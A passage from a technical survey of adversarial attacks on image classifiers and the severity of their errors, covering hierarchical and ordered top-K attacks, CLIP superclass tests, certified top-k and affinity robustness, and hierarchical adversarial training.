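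$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_y} \sum_{i \in S(y)} -\log p_i = m\,p_y - 1$$

With five labels and a probability of 90% for the correct one, the slope is 3.5. Because the slope is positive, an attack that follows it to increase the loss raises the correct label's score. The classifier becomes more confident in the correct label, and the loss grows because the sibling labels become even less likely.

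### Three attacks built on a tree

A single set of superclasses allows only two outcomes, inside or outside. Jeanneret and colleagues used the whole biological tree of iNaturalist-H and built three losses, each with a height $h$ that the attacker chooses. The attacks climb these losses with PGD. With $d(y, j)$ for the hierarchical distance between labels, they are

$$L_{\text{LHA}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j:\, d(y,j) \leq h} e^{z_j}}, \qquad L_{\text{GHA}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y} + \sum_{j \neq y:\, d(y,j) \geq h} e^{z_j}}$$

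$$L_{\text{NHA}} = -\log \frac{e^{m_{G(y)}}}{\sum_{G} e^{m_G}}, \qquad m_G = \max_{i \in G} z_i$$

The Lower Hierarchical Attack (LHA) compares the correct label only with labels close to it in the class hierarchy, so it targets mild errors. The Greater Hierarchical Attack (GHA) compares it with labels at distance $h$ or more. At $h = 1$ that includes every wrong label, so GHA is ordinary PGD. The Node-based Hierarchical Attack (NHA) works on the groups $G$ at height $h$. It scores each group by its highest logit and attacks the group $G(y)$ that contains the correct label.

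GHA and NHA differ in how they treat classes closely related to the true class. Suppose a husky image has logits of 5 for husky, 4 for malamute and 0 for fire engine, and a few steps lower husky to 3 and raise fire engine to 2. The prediction is now malamute. GHA at height 3 compares only husky with fire engine, so its loss has risen from 0.007 to 0.31 and it appears to be making good progress towards a distant error. NHA at height 2 compares animals with vehicles and now uses malamute's 4 as the animal logit, so its loss is only 0.13 and the next step lowers malamute. NHA succeeds only if it pushes every animal below some vehicle, which is harder but makes a success more severe.

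The results fit this account. Among the images whose label changed, the average mistake was 0.86 to 1.67 higher under NHA than under 50-step PGD, depending on the height, but NHA changed fewer labels. The table covers one adversarially trained network with a budget of 4/255 and a clean accuracy of 31.4%. The last two columns follow from the accuracies and average mistakes that Jeanneret and colleagues report.

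| Attack | Accuracy left | Labels changed | Mean distance of new errors | Mean distance, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHA, height 1 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 2.0 | 2.54 |
| PGD | 12.3% | 19.1% | 3.2 | 2.81 |
| GHA, height 3 | 15.1% | 16.3% | 3.8 | 2.83 |
| NHA, height 1 | 15.1% | 16.3% | 4.1 | 2.87 |
| NHA, height 3 | 16.4% | 15.0% | 4.3 | 2.85 |
| NHA, height 6 | 23.1% | 8.3% | 4.6 | 2.58 |

At height 6, where the groups are biological kingdoms, NHA changed fewer than half as many labels as PGD. Its errors were the most severe in the table, but it did less total harm than PGD, measured as the mean distance over all images. Even the best NHA setting raised that mean by only about 2%.

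Aiming for severe errors can be more useful to an attacker than these results suggest. An operator who fears only severe errors would rank these attacks differently. Each row also shows the result of only one attack, whereas a real attacker could try NHA first, use PGD where NHA failed and keep the worst result for each image.

Jeanneret and colleagues also combined NHA at height 3 with AutoAttack, and attacked every image whose predicted species belonged to the correct order, even if the species was wrong. For the network trained at 4/255, accuracy fell to 16.7% and the average mistake rose to 4.32. The mean distance over all images was therefore about 3.6, which is 28% higher than under PGD. Some of the increase must come from images the network had already labelled wrongly, where the attack made a mild mistake worse. Definitions that require the network's original prediction to be correct,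 such as the one Ma and colleagues use, leave out this kind of harm.

### Why an unrelated label costs more of the budget

A distant label usually starts with a lower logit than a near one, so the attack has to close a larger gap to the correct label. The distant label's logit must also exceed those of labels related to the correct one, as fire engine's had to exceed malamute's in the two-pixel example. A steeper gradient can offset some of this difficulty, but usually not all of it.

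*Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much more perturbation it takes to change an image's broad group than only its specific label. The paper tests attacks on an ImageNet system in which one network sorts a picture into one of eight groups, such as bird or vehicle, and a separate network for each group then picks the specific label. DeepFool needed a perturbation of 0.45% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm to change the group and 0.20% to change only the specific label. With PGD, the figures were 2.62% and 0.78%. Part of the gap may come from differences in the networks' accuracy, which was 96% for the one that picks the group and 78% to 90% for the others.

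Even an error between broad groups may reflect something in the picture. In one of Heidarizadeh and colleagues' examples, their own attack changed the predicted class from "vehicle" to "clothes" by shifting the network's attention from the car to the person inside it.

Distant targets vary in difficulty. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that some target classes needed substantially larger perturbations than others, so the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks, though modest on average, varies widely by target class.

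*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing* tested the effect of similarity by aiming its five attacks at the least similar label as well as the most similar one. The table gives the range of success rates across three undefended networks when CLIP was used to choose the targets.

| Attack | Most similar label | Least similar label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Momentum iterative method, a relative of PGD | 94–100% | 80–100% |
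| Carlini and Wagner | 26–47% | 1–9% |
| SPSA, which estimates gradients from outputs | 20–36% | 0–1% |
| One-step gradient sign | 12–27% | 0–1% |

PGD reached similar and unrelated target labels equally often. The weaker attacks reached similar labels fairly often but almost never reached unrelated ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack can do far better, so its settings here were probably light. Whether missing the target was harmless depended on the attack. With the least similar label as the target, the one-step attack still changed the prediction on 88% to 94% of images, and SPSA did so on 90% to 97%. When Carlini and Wagner's attack missed, the prediction almost always stayed the same.

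The label furthest in meaning is also not the furthest as measured by the classifier's own weights. The study's dissimilarity metric, which ranks labels by the classifier's last-layer weights, would average about 0.5 for wrong labels drawn at random. With least-similar targets, the highest value for any attack and network was 0.57 when the targets were selected using CLIP and 0.49 when they were selected using WordNet. Even attacks that nearly always produced the target label therefore scored only about as high as random labels would. People may still find these errors absurd, and their judgment is probably the better test of severity.

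Undefended and adversarially trained networks differ because of where their boundaries lie relative to the budget. Suppose that malamute is reachable at a distance of 0.5 and fire engine at 1.1. With a budget of 3, an attacker can reach either, so the extra distance to fire engine doesn't matter. If training moves both boundaries five times as far away, to 2.5 and 5.5, an attacker with the same budget can reach malamute but not fire engine. At 8/255, undefended networks seem to be in the first situation for nearly every image, which fits the 0% in both superclass studies. Adversarially trained networks are in between, so the choice of target starts to matter. For Kumano and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet network, trying every label instead of just the most promising one lowered superclass accuracy from 27.5% to 20.6%.

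### Asking CLIP for the superclass

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embedding of a short text for each candidate label, such as "This is a photo of a husky", and picking the closest. Because the list of labels isn't fixed, a tester can replace the specific labels with superclasses without retraining the model.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, did this with CLIP models that other researchers had hardened by adversarial training on ImageNet's specific labels. They compared these models with their own, trained on several levels of the hierarchy. The table compares theirs with TeCoA, one of the hardened models, under AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255. The figures for specific labels are averages over 15 datasets.

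| Model | Specific labels, clean | Specific labels, attacked | Superclasses, clean | Superclasses, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6% | 37.6% | 61.8% | 47.2% |
| Trained on several levels | 62.1% | 42.7% | 71.7% | 57.1% |

TeCoA seems to do worse on superclasses under attack mainly because it recognises them less well to begin with. It is about ten percentage points behind when the attack targets superclass prompts, but it is also about ten points behind on clean images, and the attack lowers each model's accuracy by about 14.6 points. Dong and colleagues conclude instead that robustness on specific labels does not carry over to superclasses.

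The same experiments give clearer evidence that an attack has to target the level of label being tested. Images made to fool TeCoA on specific labels lowered its superclass accuracy by 6.5 points, less than half the loss from images made to fool it on superclasses. Oddly, the model trained on several levels was slightly more accurate on specific labels when shown images made to fool it on superclasses (63.3%) than when shown clean images (62.1%).

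Ma, Kumano and their colleagues measured superclass accuracy by looking up the parent of the predicted specific label. Asking CLIP to choose between superclasses directly is a different test. Suppose an attacked husky photograph has a similarity of 0.31 to the text for "husky", 0.22 to "fire engine", 0.24 to "dog" and 0.25 to "vehicle". CLIP picks "vehicle" when choosing between the superclasses, but "husky", whose parent is dog, when choosing between the specific labels. With separate superclass prompts, superclass accuracy can also be lower than accuracy on the specific labels for the same images, which is impossible when parents are looked up because every correct label has the correct parent.

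TeCoA's 47.2% is therefore relevant to a system that uses CLIP to tell whether a picture shows a dog or a vehicle. For a system that uses CLIP to choose among 1,000 specific classes, a tester would have to run a superclass attack on the specific prompts and look up the superclass of each predicted class.

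## Changes in the ranking, and guarantees that permit harmless ones

An attack that can't change the top label may change the order of the labels below it. How much harm this does depends on who or what uses the rest of the list. A shopping app that identifies products from a photo shows several matches, and a doctor using a diagnostic classifier may consider its first few suggestions. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Chinese shopping sites. A small patch on the item moved the correct product to second place on one site and below second on the other.

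A ranking change can also make an existing mistake worse. Suppose a skin classifier ranks "harmless mole" first and "melanoma" second for a photograph of a melanoma. A doctor who reads the top three suggestions would still check for cancer. If an attack pushes "melanoma" down to sixth, the doctor may not. Top-1 error stays the same, and so does the attack success rate, which only covers images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

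Some programs combine several lists. An object tracker might average the probabilities from a few video frames and act on the label with the highest average. In a hypothetical case, an attacker alters the first two frames, and the third is an unaltered but poor view of a pedestrian.

| Frame | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, each | pedestrian 45%, cyclist 35%, pole 10% | pedestrian 45%, pole 40%, cyclist 5% |
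| 3 | pole 50%, pedestrian 20%, cyclist 15% | the same |
| Average | pedestrian 37%, cyclist 28%, pole 23% | pole 43%, pedestrian 37%, cyclist 8% |

Both altered frames still have pedestrian on top, so top-1 error doesn't register the attack, but the tracker now reports a pole.

Even when only the top label is used, a change in the ranking below it can make that label less secure. If the logits are 5 for husky, 4 for malamute and 1 for sled, an attack that raises sled to 4.6 makes it the runner-up and cuts husky's lead from 1 to 0.4. Compression or blur might later be enough to change the label. If the attack instead puts Samoyed second with a logit of 4 and malamute drops to third, husky's lead is still 1.

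Otherwise a ranking change does no harm. A change below first place doesn't affect a program that uses only the top label, and a change in fortieth place doesn't affect one that shows five suggestions. Swapping two labels also has no effect if the program takes the same action for both.

### Forcing a whole list

Most research on attacking the list goes well beyond reordering it. In *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, Zhang and Wu (2019) first checked where ordinary attacks leave the correct label. Carlini and Wagner's attack, run with a long search for the smallest perturbation, changed the top label of every ImageNet photograph tested, but the correct label stayed in the top five for 87% of them, with an average rank of 2.6. Ten steps of PGD also changed every top label, but left the correct label in the top five for only 6.7% of the photographs, with an average rank of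 306. PGD used far larger perturbations, which probably explains much of the difference.

To push the correct label further down, Zhang and Wu proposed the ordered top-K attack. The attacker chooses $K$ wrong labels, $t_1$ to $t_K$, and succeeds only if the classifier ranks them first and in that order:

$$z_{t_1} > z_{t_2} > \dots > z_{t_K} > z_j \quad \text{for every other label } j$$

The correct label can't be one of the targets, so it falls to place $K+1$ or lower.

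Their method, adversarial distillation, starts from the list of probabilities that the attacker wants. The first target gets a logit of 10, and each later target gets 0.3 less than the one before. All other labels get logits near zero, slightly higher if their names are close in meaning to the targets. With five targets on ImageNet, and exactly zero for the rest, softmax gives the targets about 33%, 24%, 18%, 13% and 10%, which leaves 1.5% for the other 995 labels. If $P$ is this list and $p(x+\delta)$ is the classifier's output, the attack minimizes

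$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,P\right) + \|\delta\|_2$$

The KL divergence measures how far the output is from the desired list, and $\lambda$ weights this distance against the size of the perturbation.

In tests on a standard ResNet-50, the attack forced five randomly chosen labels into the specified order on all 1,000 photographs when it used nine values of $\lambda$ and 1,000 steps for each. The perturbations had an average $\ell_2$ length of 1.35, compared with 0.47 for forcing a single label. With 30 steps per value, the attack succeeded on 81% of photographs, and an extended version of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 29%.

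The size of the perturbation also depended on which labels were targeted. In the longer search, it averaged 0.65 when the targets were the five wrong labels with the highest clean scores and 1.47 when they were the five with the lowest. Choosing targets by the similarity of their names made less difference (1.05 for the most similar and 1.39 for the least). As with ordinary attacks, the classifier's ranking predicted which targets were easy better than name similarity did.

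Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023) extended the attack to longer lists in *QuadAttacK* and found that using earlier losses could undo progress already made. Suppose the attacker wants labels 2, 3 and 1 on top, in that order, and the current ranking is 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The targets are already in the right relative order, and only labels 4 and 5 are in the way. A loss that only raises all three targets may scramble them, giving 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 at the next step.

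QuadAttacK avoids this by using the fact that a network's last layer is linear. If $\bar z$ is the list of features for the current image, the logits are $A\bar z + B$, so requiring a particular order amounts to a set of linear inequalities, 999 of them on ImageNet. At every step the attack finds the nearest features that satisfy them all:

$$\min_{\hat z}\ \|\hat z - \bar z\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(A\hat z + B) \geq \eta$$

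Each row of $D$ subtracts one logit from another, and $\eta$, set to 0.2, is a small gap that prevents ties. This is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves exactly. The attack then changes the image slightly to move its features towards $\hat z$, and repeats.

In a simple case, the features are the logits themselves, with 5 for husky, 4 for malamute and 0 for fire engine. If the attacker wants the reverse order, the nearest solution is 2.8 for husky, 3.0 for malamute and 3.2 for fire engine. The fire engine now ranks first by only 0.2. Paniagua and colleagues often saw such narrow gaps in real attacks when the targets were very different from the original predictions, so a forced order may not survive much noise added afterwards.

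The table gives the average success rate on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random targets. The first two networks are convolutional and the other two are vision transformers.

| Network | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 25.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 98.5% | 91.8% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 84.8% | 70.6% | 59.6% |
| DEiT-S | 95.3% | 97.8% | 93.1% | 75.0% |

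The figures for five labels come from runs of 30 steps with nine settings of $\lambda$, and the others come from single runs of 60 steps. This difference is probably why five labels can look harder to force than ten. In 60 steps, adversarial distillation forced ten labels on only 10% of photographs for ResNet-50 and 51% for DenseNet-121, and it never forced 15 or 20.

These rates don't apply to a fixed perturbation budget, because the attack penalizes large perturbations without capping them. On ResNet-50, the largest change to any pixel value averaged about 4/255 for one label, 14/255 for ten and 24/255 for twenty. None of the four networks had any defence. The attack also needs access to the network's internal parameters, and the images it produces rarely fool other networks.

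Paniagua and colleagues illustrate why order matters with a tool that sorts mammograms into seven levels of cancer risk. An attacker who wants to delay a patient's treatment could replace "very high" with the ranking "moderate, low, minimal". A ranking of "low, very high, minimal" would look odd and might alert someone. The harm here comes from the wrong top label, and the order beneath it only helps hide the attack. A severity score for the top label would therefore include the damage but not the lower chance of discovery.

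An attack that only reorders the labels already near the top is much weaker, because it can leave the correct label first and doesn't have to move an unrelated label past hundreds of others. By the boundary formula, the second and third labels swap places after a perturbation of about $(z_2 - z_3)/\|g_2 - g_3\|_2$, which is tiny if they are nearly tied. Researchers seldom measure how often such reorderings succeed, probably because they don't change top-1 or top-5 error. The success rates above don't measure this either, since every success also pushes the correct label out of the top $K$. The same is true of unordered top-K attacks, which accept the chosen labels in any order (120 orders for five labels).

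### Keeping the correct label in the top k

A failed attack doesn't show that a stronger one would fail. A defender who needs more assurance can use a certificate, a guarantee that no perturbation within the budget can cause a specified change. Most certificates rule out any change of the top label. In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) derived a certificate for a weaker property, that the correct label stays among the $k$ highest-ranked. Their intended applications were recommender systems, web search and commercial image-recognition services, where people use several labels.

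Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one that is easier to analyse. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and runs the original classifier on each. The smoothed classifier ranks the labels by the share of copies assigned to each label. A small perturbation can shift these shares only by a limited amount, because the distributions of noisy copies for the original and altered images largely overlap.

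Let $p$ be the correct label's share, and let $Q_t$ be the combined share of the $t$ weakest among its $k$ strongest rivals. For each $t$ from 1 to $k$, there is a radius $R_t$ that solves

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R_t}{\sigma}\right) = \frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(Q_t) + \frac{R_t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. The left side is the lowest share to which a perturbation of length $R_t$ could reduce the correct label. The right side is the highest average share that the $t$ rivals could reach. At least one of them must be at or below that average, so for any shorter perturbation the correct label stays ahead of at least one of the $k$ rivals and remains in the top $k$. The certified radius is the largest $R_t$.

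Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the shares are 50% for husky, 20% for malamute and 20% for Samoyed. The certified radius for husky remaining the top label is 0.21. Comparing husky with one rival at a time also gives 0.21 for husky remaining in the top two, but considering both rivals together increases this to 0.26, because an attacker would have to raise both rivals' shares above husky's. If malamute had 30% and Samoyed 10%, the radius would be 0.13 for the top label and 0.32 for the top two.

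The exact shares are unknown in practice, so Jia and colleagues estimated bounds on them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Their guarantee holds with at least 99.9% probability, and the method abstains when it can't certify any radius. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the original classifier, no larger radius can be certified with Gaussian noise.

For $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 0.5, they certified that the correct label would stay first for 46.6% of ImageNet photographs, in the top three for 57.8% and in the top five for 62.8%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 45.2% for the top label, 58.8% for the top two and 67.2% for the top three. The gaps between the ImageNet figures were about as large as the gaps between top-1, top-3 and top-5 accuracy without an attack, so the higher figures seem to come more from the usual leniency of top-k scoring than from any special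 resistance to attack.

Like top-5 error, the certificate doesn't depend on which label comes first. If an attack puts fire engine first and husky second, the top-5 guarantee still holds.

Similar guarantees already existed for patch attacks, in which the attacker can change a small square of the picture in any way. Zhou and colleagues made these guarantees more precise with CostCert, a method that classifies many narrow strips of the picture separately and counts each strip's label as one vote. A patch can alter only the strips it touches.

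In one example, 17 strips give nine votes to panda, four to dog and four to cat, and a patch can touch at most three strips. In the worst position it touches three panda strips, leaving panda with six votes. Earlier methods compared panda with each rival separately. Either dog or cat could gain three votes and reach seven, so these methods had to allow for panda falling to third place. But the attacker has only three votes, and raising both rivals to panda's six would take four, so panda must stay in the top two. CostCert certifies an image if, for every possible position of the patch, pushing the correct label out of the top $k$ would take more votes than the attacker has.

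By counting correctly, CostCert certified 69.6% of ImageNet photographs for the top five labels against a patch covering 1% of the image, compared with 58.5% for the older one-at-a-time comparisons on the same classifier. For the top label alone, both methods certified 46.1%. Against a patch 96 pixels square, about 18% of the image, the older method certified no images, while CostCert certified between 29.9% and 57.3% for the top five or ten labels, depending on the dataset.

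One of those datasets consists of German road signs. With a patch covering 2.4% of the image, CostCert certified 30.1% of the signs for the top label and 66.8% for the top five. The top-label figure is the relevant one for driving, because a car has to act on a single reading of a sign.

### Certifying a set of labels

Both of these methods score a certificate by checking the correct label, which nobody knows when the classifier is in use. Leino and Fredrikson raise this objection to the work of Jia and colleagues, and they add that certifying only the predicted label would miss the point, since any of the top $k$ labels might be correct. They therefore certify the whole set of likely labels. Let $F^k(x)$ be the $k$ labels with the highest logits. A classifier is top-k robust at $x$ if

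$$F^k(x') = F^k(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon$$

The order within the set may change, but no label may enter or leave.

A classifier can be robust in the ordinary top-1 sense without being top-2 robust. Suppose the logits are 5 for husky, 3 for malamute and 2.6 for Samoyed, and the attacker can move each one by up to 0.8. Husky can't fall below 4.2 and malamute can't rise above 3.8, so the classifier is top-1 robust on this input. But malamute can fall to 2.2 while Samoyed rises to 3.4, which changes the top two from husky and malamute to husky and Samoyed, so the classifier is not top-2 robust. Accuracy works differently, because a prediction that is correct by the top-1 standard is always correct by the top-2 standard.

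Leino and Fredrikson therefore define relaxed top-K robustness, which requires only that the classifier be top-k robust for some $k$ from 1 to $K$. Any input that passes the ordinary test also passes this one, with $k = 1$. A husky photograph that could be misclassified as a malamute but as nothing else passes with $k = 2$.

To certify this, they need a limit on how fast the logits can change. Let $\kappa_{ji}$ be the most that the difference between logits $j$ and $i$ can change per unit of perturbation. The calculation is

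$$m^k(x) = \min_{j \in F^k(x)}\left(z_j - \max_{i \notin F^k(x)}\left(z_i + \epsilon\,\kappa_{ji}\right)\right), \qquad m(x) = \max_{k \leq K} m^k(x)$$

For each $k$, the method finds the smallest lead that any label inside the set would keep over any label outside it after the worst possible change. If that lead is positive, the set is safe. In the following example, the logits are 5.0 for husky, 4.6 for malamute, 3.2 for Samoyed and 0.5 for fire engine, and a perturbation within the budget can change the difference between any two logits by at most 1.

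| k | Set | Lowest logit inside | Highest logit outside | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | husky | 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | husky, malamute | 4.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | husky, malamute, Samoyed | 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

An ordinary certificate fails because malamute might rank above husky after an attack, but the relaxed certificate succeeds with $k = 2$ or $k = 3$. With either value, the attacker can't make the classifier predict "fire engine".

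The network carries out this check itself through an extra "reject" output. This output's score is the highest logit minus $m(x)$, so the network rejects the image when the margin is negative. The result holds with certainty and takes a single run of the network, whereas randomized smoothing needs many thousands. However, the limits $\kappa_{ji}$ are products of per-layer bounds and can greatly overstate how much the logits change, so the network may reject images on which no attack could succeed.

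The relaxed definition does not require the labels in a set to be alike. If a classifier gives high scores to both husky and fire engine, it can certify that pair, and an attacker may still swap one for the other. Under affinity robustness, the designer lists groups of labels that the classifier may confuse, and a set $F^k(x)$ counts only if it fits inside one of them. In the example above, the certificate still holds, with a margin of 0.4, if the only group is {husky, malamute}, but it fails if the only group is {husky, Samoyed}.

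Groups can overlap, unlike the superclasses of a tree. Leino and Fredrikson show why this is useful with a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which uses measurements such as altitude and speed, rather than images, to choose between hard left, left, straight on, right and hard right. Their groups are the pairs of neighbouring instructions, so an attacker might change "left" to "straight on" but not to "right". On synthetic data, the network was correct and certified for 74.9% of inputs, and a whole batch took milliseconds. An earlier method for the same property took an average of 7.6 hours per certified input.

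Affinity robustness is stricter than necessary to rule out distant errors. Suppose the logits are 5.0 for husky, 4.4 for malamute and 3.5 for sled, an attack within the budget can again change the difference between any two logits by 1, and the designer allows only husky and malamute to be confused. Sled can't overtake husky, so the top label will always be one of the two dogs. But sled can overtake malamute and enter the top two, so the certificate fails and the network rejects the image, even though this change in ranking is harmless. The groups also ignore the direction of an error. If the designer allows an edible mushroom to be called poisonous, a poisonous one can also be called edible. Only a certificate weighted by a cost matrix can avoid this.

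### How much of the gain is real

Leino and Fredrikson trained a separate network for each kind of guarantee, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.141. EuroSAT contains satellite images in ten land-use classes. The certified figure is the share of images whose correct label is in a certified set.

| Dataset and guarantee | Certified accuracy | Rejected | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, standard | 0.749 | 0.204 | 0.862 |
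| EuroSAT, relaxed top-3 | 0.908 | 0.073 | 0.987 |
| EuroSAT, affinity | 0.819 | 0.151 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 0.281 | 0.640 | 0.473 |
| CIFAR-100, relaxed top-5 | 0.360 | 0.562 | 0.706 |
| CIFAR-100, affinity by superclass | 0.323 | 0.599 | 0.520 |

EuroSAT suits a relaxed guarantee because its labels overlap. Every picture has one label, but a highway may cross a river or run through farmland. The standard network rejected 39% of the highway pictures, and the relaxed network certified 72% of those, often with label sets such as highway and annual crop. The affinity groups in the table allow confusion with highway or river, which can look alike in small pictures, and between annual and permanent crops. These few exceptions account for 44% of the gain from the relaxed top-3 guarantee.

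Certified accuracy must rise partly because the test is easier. A random set of three labels contains the correct one 30% of the time on EuroSAT, and clean accuracy in the table also rises because its definition is looser too. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network's certified accuracy was about half its clean accuracy (0.360 against 0.706), a lower proportion than for the standard network (0.281 against 0.473). The scoring is also generous, because if several sets are safe for an image, only the largest has to contain the correct label.

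Some of the gain seems to come from better training. Of the CIFAR-100 images that the standard network rejected, the relaxed network certified 5% (about 3% of all images) for a single label, which is the original, harder test. This doesn't establish a net gain, because the figure doesn't subtract any images that only the standard network certified for a single label.

A comparison between the two relaxed networks is more convincing because it applies the same test to both. For 22% of the images that the relaxed top-5 network certified, the set included labels from more than one superclass. Leino and Fredrikson calculate that if that network had to respect superclasses, its rejection rate would be 16% higher, at about 65% of all images. The network trained with superclass groups rejected 60%. Training for the guarantee therefore made more images certifiable than relabelling another network's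 results would have.

Another response to the objection is to give less credit for vaguer guarantees. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) does this for segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a picture. Earlier methods gave no guarantee for a pixel whose label kept changing under noise. These changes are often between related labels, such as car and truck, so the new method certifies such a pixel as "vehicle". It uses one batch of noisy copies of the picture to choose how broad the label should be and a fresh batch to test that label, because reusing the first batch would invalidate the test.

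The score for a correctly certified label $v$ depends on how many specific labels it covers, written $G(v)$, out of $C$ in total:

$$\text{information gain} = \frac{\log C - \log G(v)}{\log C}$$

A specific label scores 1, and a label that covers everything scores 0. In one street-scene dataset with 19 labels, "human" covers "person" and "rider" and scores 0.76. The table compares the earlier method with the adaptive one on 100 pictures from each of four datasets.

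| Dataset | Pixels without a certificate | Average information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3% → 5.2% | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| ACDC | 21.8% → 16.4% | 0.62 → 0.63 |
| PASCAL-Context | 20.6% → 16.1% | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| COCO-Stuff | 21.7% → 14.2% | 0.52 → 0.54 |

The method left about a quarter to a third fewer pixels uncertified, but its score improved by only 0.01 or 0.02 after the discount for vagueness. Anani and colleagues had also tuned the method on each dataset to maximize this score. The discount depends on how many labels a group contains, not on how dangerous it is to confuse them. A certificate that gave only a death cap's genus would get partial credit, even though it would still allow the deadly confusion with Caesar's mushroom.

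## Training classifiers to fail less severely

Most attempts to make severe errors rarer change how the network learns, and most of them build on adversarial training. In ordinary training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on clean photographs. Adversarial training first attacks each photograph, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked version, keeping the correct label. With $\theta$ for the weights, the aim is

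$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

The attack computes the inner maximum, and learning adjusts the weights to reach the outer minimum. Because the weights keep changing, the attack has to run again on every pass through the data, which is slow. In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (Abreu, Vaska and Helus, 2022), each pass took about one minute with ordinary training and ten with adversarial training.

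Both halves of the formula normally use cross-entropy, which doesn't measure how wrong the new label is. Adversarial training still prevents many severe errors. When Ma and colleagues searched for labels outside the correct superclass, adversarial training raised the share of images whose label stayed within that superclass from zero to 72.0% on CIFAR-10 and 24.6% on CIFAR-100. A method that accounts for severity has to improve on those figures to be worth using.

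### A coarse network and several fine ones

Ma and colleagues' own defence, the hierarchical adversarially robust network (HAR), splits the task between separate networks. A coarse network learns to choose a superclass from all the training images. Each superclass also has a fine network, which learns to tell its labels apart from images of that superclass alone. All of them go through adversarial training independently. For a label $y$ in superclass $z$, the system multiplies two probabilities:

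$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

The coarse network gives $P(z \mid x)$, and the fine network for $z$ gives $P(y \mid x, z)$. The classifier predicts the label $y$ with the largest product of these two probabilities.

This design can output a vehicle label even when the coarse network favors animal. Suppose that, for an attacked husky photograph, the coarse network assigns 55% to animal and 45% to vehicle. The animal network splits its probability evenly between husky and malamute, while the vehicle network assigns 95% to fire engine. Multiplying these probabilities gives husky and malamute 27.5% each and fire engine 42.8%, so the system outputs "fire engine". The vehicle network's probabilities must sum to 100% across vehicles whatever the picture shows, and it has never been trained on a dog. An attacker can exploit this, which may be why the search against the whole adversarially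 trained system did more damage than an attack on its coarse network alone.

The table compares single networks with HAR. The last column shows the share of images that kept a label from the right superclass under the search with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Right superclass under the search |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 84.3% → 79.8% | 72.0% → 79.5% |
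| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.7% → 77.8% | 79.8% → 81.2% |
| 25 labels of CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 62.0% → 57.5% | 42.2% → 52.3% |
| 25 labels of CIFAR-100, TRADES | 59.3% → 55.4% | 48.0% → 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 58.6% → 48.5% | 24.0% → 24.4% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.1% → 46.6% | 28.8% → 28.9% |

Ma and colleagues call the improvement on CIFAR-100 significant, but they ran that search on 1,000 images, so the two gains amount to four images and one image. These results use 200 attack steps per target. With 20 steps, HAR gained 1.2 points with adversarial training and lost 0.8 with TRADES. HAR also had about 103 million parameters on CIFAR-100, four times as many as the single network. Even without an attack, HAR put 66.2% of images in the right superclass, compared with 69.8% for the single network.

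On CIFAR-10, the HAR system reduced severe errors in the worst case, even though it was the smaller of the two. With adversarial training, it cut the share of images that the search could push between animals and vehicles from 28.0% to 20.5%. But errors of any kind under untargeted PGD rose from 52.4% to 56.2%.

The benefit may disappear on the full CIFAR-100 because each fine network trains on only a twentieth of the images, and any of the 19 fine networks for the wrong superclasses can give a confident wrong label.

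### The weakest component

Some hierarchical classifiers commit to a superclass before they look for a label. A root classifier sends the image to one leaf classifier, which can answer only with labels from its own group. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, show that such a system is only as robust as its weakest component, because an attacker who wants any wrong label needs to fool only one of them. If no perturbation shorter than $r_{\text{root}}$ can change the root's choice, and none shorter than $r_{\text{leaf}}$ can change the answer of the leaf classifier that handles the image, the guarantee for the whole is

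$$r = \min(r_{\text{root}},\, r_{\text{leaf}})$$

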